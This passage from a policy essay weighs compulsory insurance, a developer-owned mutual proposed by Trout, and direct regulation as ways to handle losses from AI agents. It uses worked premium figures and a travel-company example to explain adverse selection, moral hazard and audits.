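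The second measure is a working group of state and federal officials that would map AI exclusions across the country and advise on how broad they should be. It would also set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began imposing a similar requirement for cyber risk in 2019. A deadline would reveal gaps in cover, but it would probably also lead insurers to exclude AI from more policies. More deployers would then have to decide whether to buy separate AI cover, which is when adverse selection becomes a problem.

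### What compulsory insurance would change

A law could require deployers to buy insurance. If all three groups had to buy $10 million of cover, insurers could charge everyone the average expected loss of $400,000. This would stop the unravelling, because the safest deployers could not go uninsured. But they would pay four times their expected loss, and any whose agent was worth less than $400,000 a year would do better to switch it off.

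Compulsory cover would make audits more attractive, though. A safe deployer could save $300,000 in premium by proving that it was safe, so it would pay for the $50,000 audit that it refused when cover was optional. Insurers would have a reason to offer audits because they could win these customers from rivals.

Moral hazard would remain even if the law required insurance, because full cover at a fixed premium removes an organisation's reason to pay for safeguards. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can even reduce care when insurers cannot observe how careful policyholders are, so insurers would still have to check safeguards during the year.

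Adverse selection can also occur above a legal minimum. If the law required only $1 million of cover, riskier deployers might still be the keenest to buy a further $9 million.

Trout thinks a broad insurance mandate that included deployers would achieve little. He imagines one with coverage limits of around $100 million that covered many small, frequent accidents and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would spread their attention over many policies and spend little on preventing losses under each one. Competition might push prices too low, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

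This argument is more convincing about catastrophes than about ordinary deployers. Trout wants a policy that makes frontier AI safer, so he gives little weight to a mandate that would mainly compensate people harmed by everyday mistakes. That compensation could matter a good deal to a customer who loses money because of a small company's AI agent.

### A mutual for the companies that build models

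Trout would instead require cover only from the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and only for specified catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count. According to insurers he spoke to, a few insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, or $18–30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

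The government would therefore encourage AI companies to form a mutual. If they refused, it would threaten to make the insurance industry jointly provide cover at a higher price. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would share the savings from safety research and could lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies have done. A single insurer would also have less reason to fear that a rival would copy its safety advice and take its customers.

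Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price each AI company's risk. Trout admits that this will be hard, but says that insurers can still require particular safeguards, and that even a crude price would discourage companies from expanding recklessly. Insurers might also lobby to limit liability, but Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side. He is more concerned that private rules might discourage governments from developing their own expertise, though he notes that insurers have sometimes pushed for stricter laws, including the requirement for airbags.

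The small number of members seems a bigger problem. If five companies formed the mutual and one had a $2 billion loss, each member's share would be $400 million. The members would also be judging the safety of their direct competitors, and would be tempted to go easy on one another. Trout himself points out that under negligence law, a monopoly insurer may have little interest in research that raises the standard of care courts expect.

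The mutual would help deployers only indirectly. If it made models safer, deployers' insurers would face less accumulation risk. But the mutual would not inspect the travel company's refund limits, and the provider's standard terms could still leave the company with most of its own losses.

### Regulating safety directly

Schwarcz and Wolff favour direct regulation over relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. Cyber insurers had more than two decades to learn which safeguards worked, but mostly set premiums by company size and industry. A regulator can ban a practice without pricing its risk, and it doesn't risk losing customers when it asks hard questions. It can also require companies to report incidents in a standard form, as Schwarcz and Wolff recommend.

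This argument is strong where the harm is serious and the safeguard is well understood. For example, a law could require an agent's operator to keep logs even if nobody knows how often agents fail. Every deployer would have to comply, including those too small for an insurer to audit and those that buy no insurance. The logs would also help insurers establish what caused a loss.

Trout replies that regulators will have as much trouble assessing frontier models as insurers do, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. CSIS adds that American cybersecurity laws covered only narrow areas and often arrived late, while insurers could change their requirements faster. The comparison is a little unfair to regulators, since the insurers' requirements were often weak. But a rule that specifies a filter could become obsolete within months. If the rule required only reasonable safeguards,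 somebody would still have to inspect the travel company to decide whether it had them, and for a small deployer the inspection could cost more than the losses it prevented.
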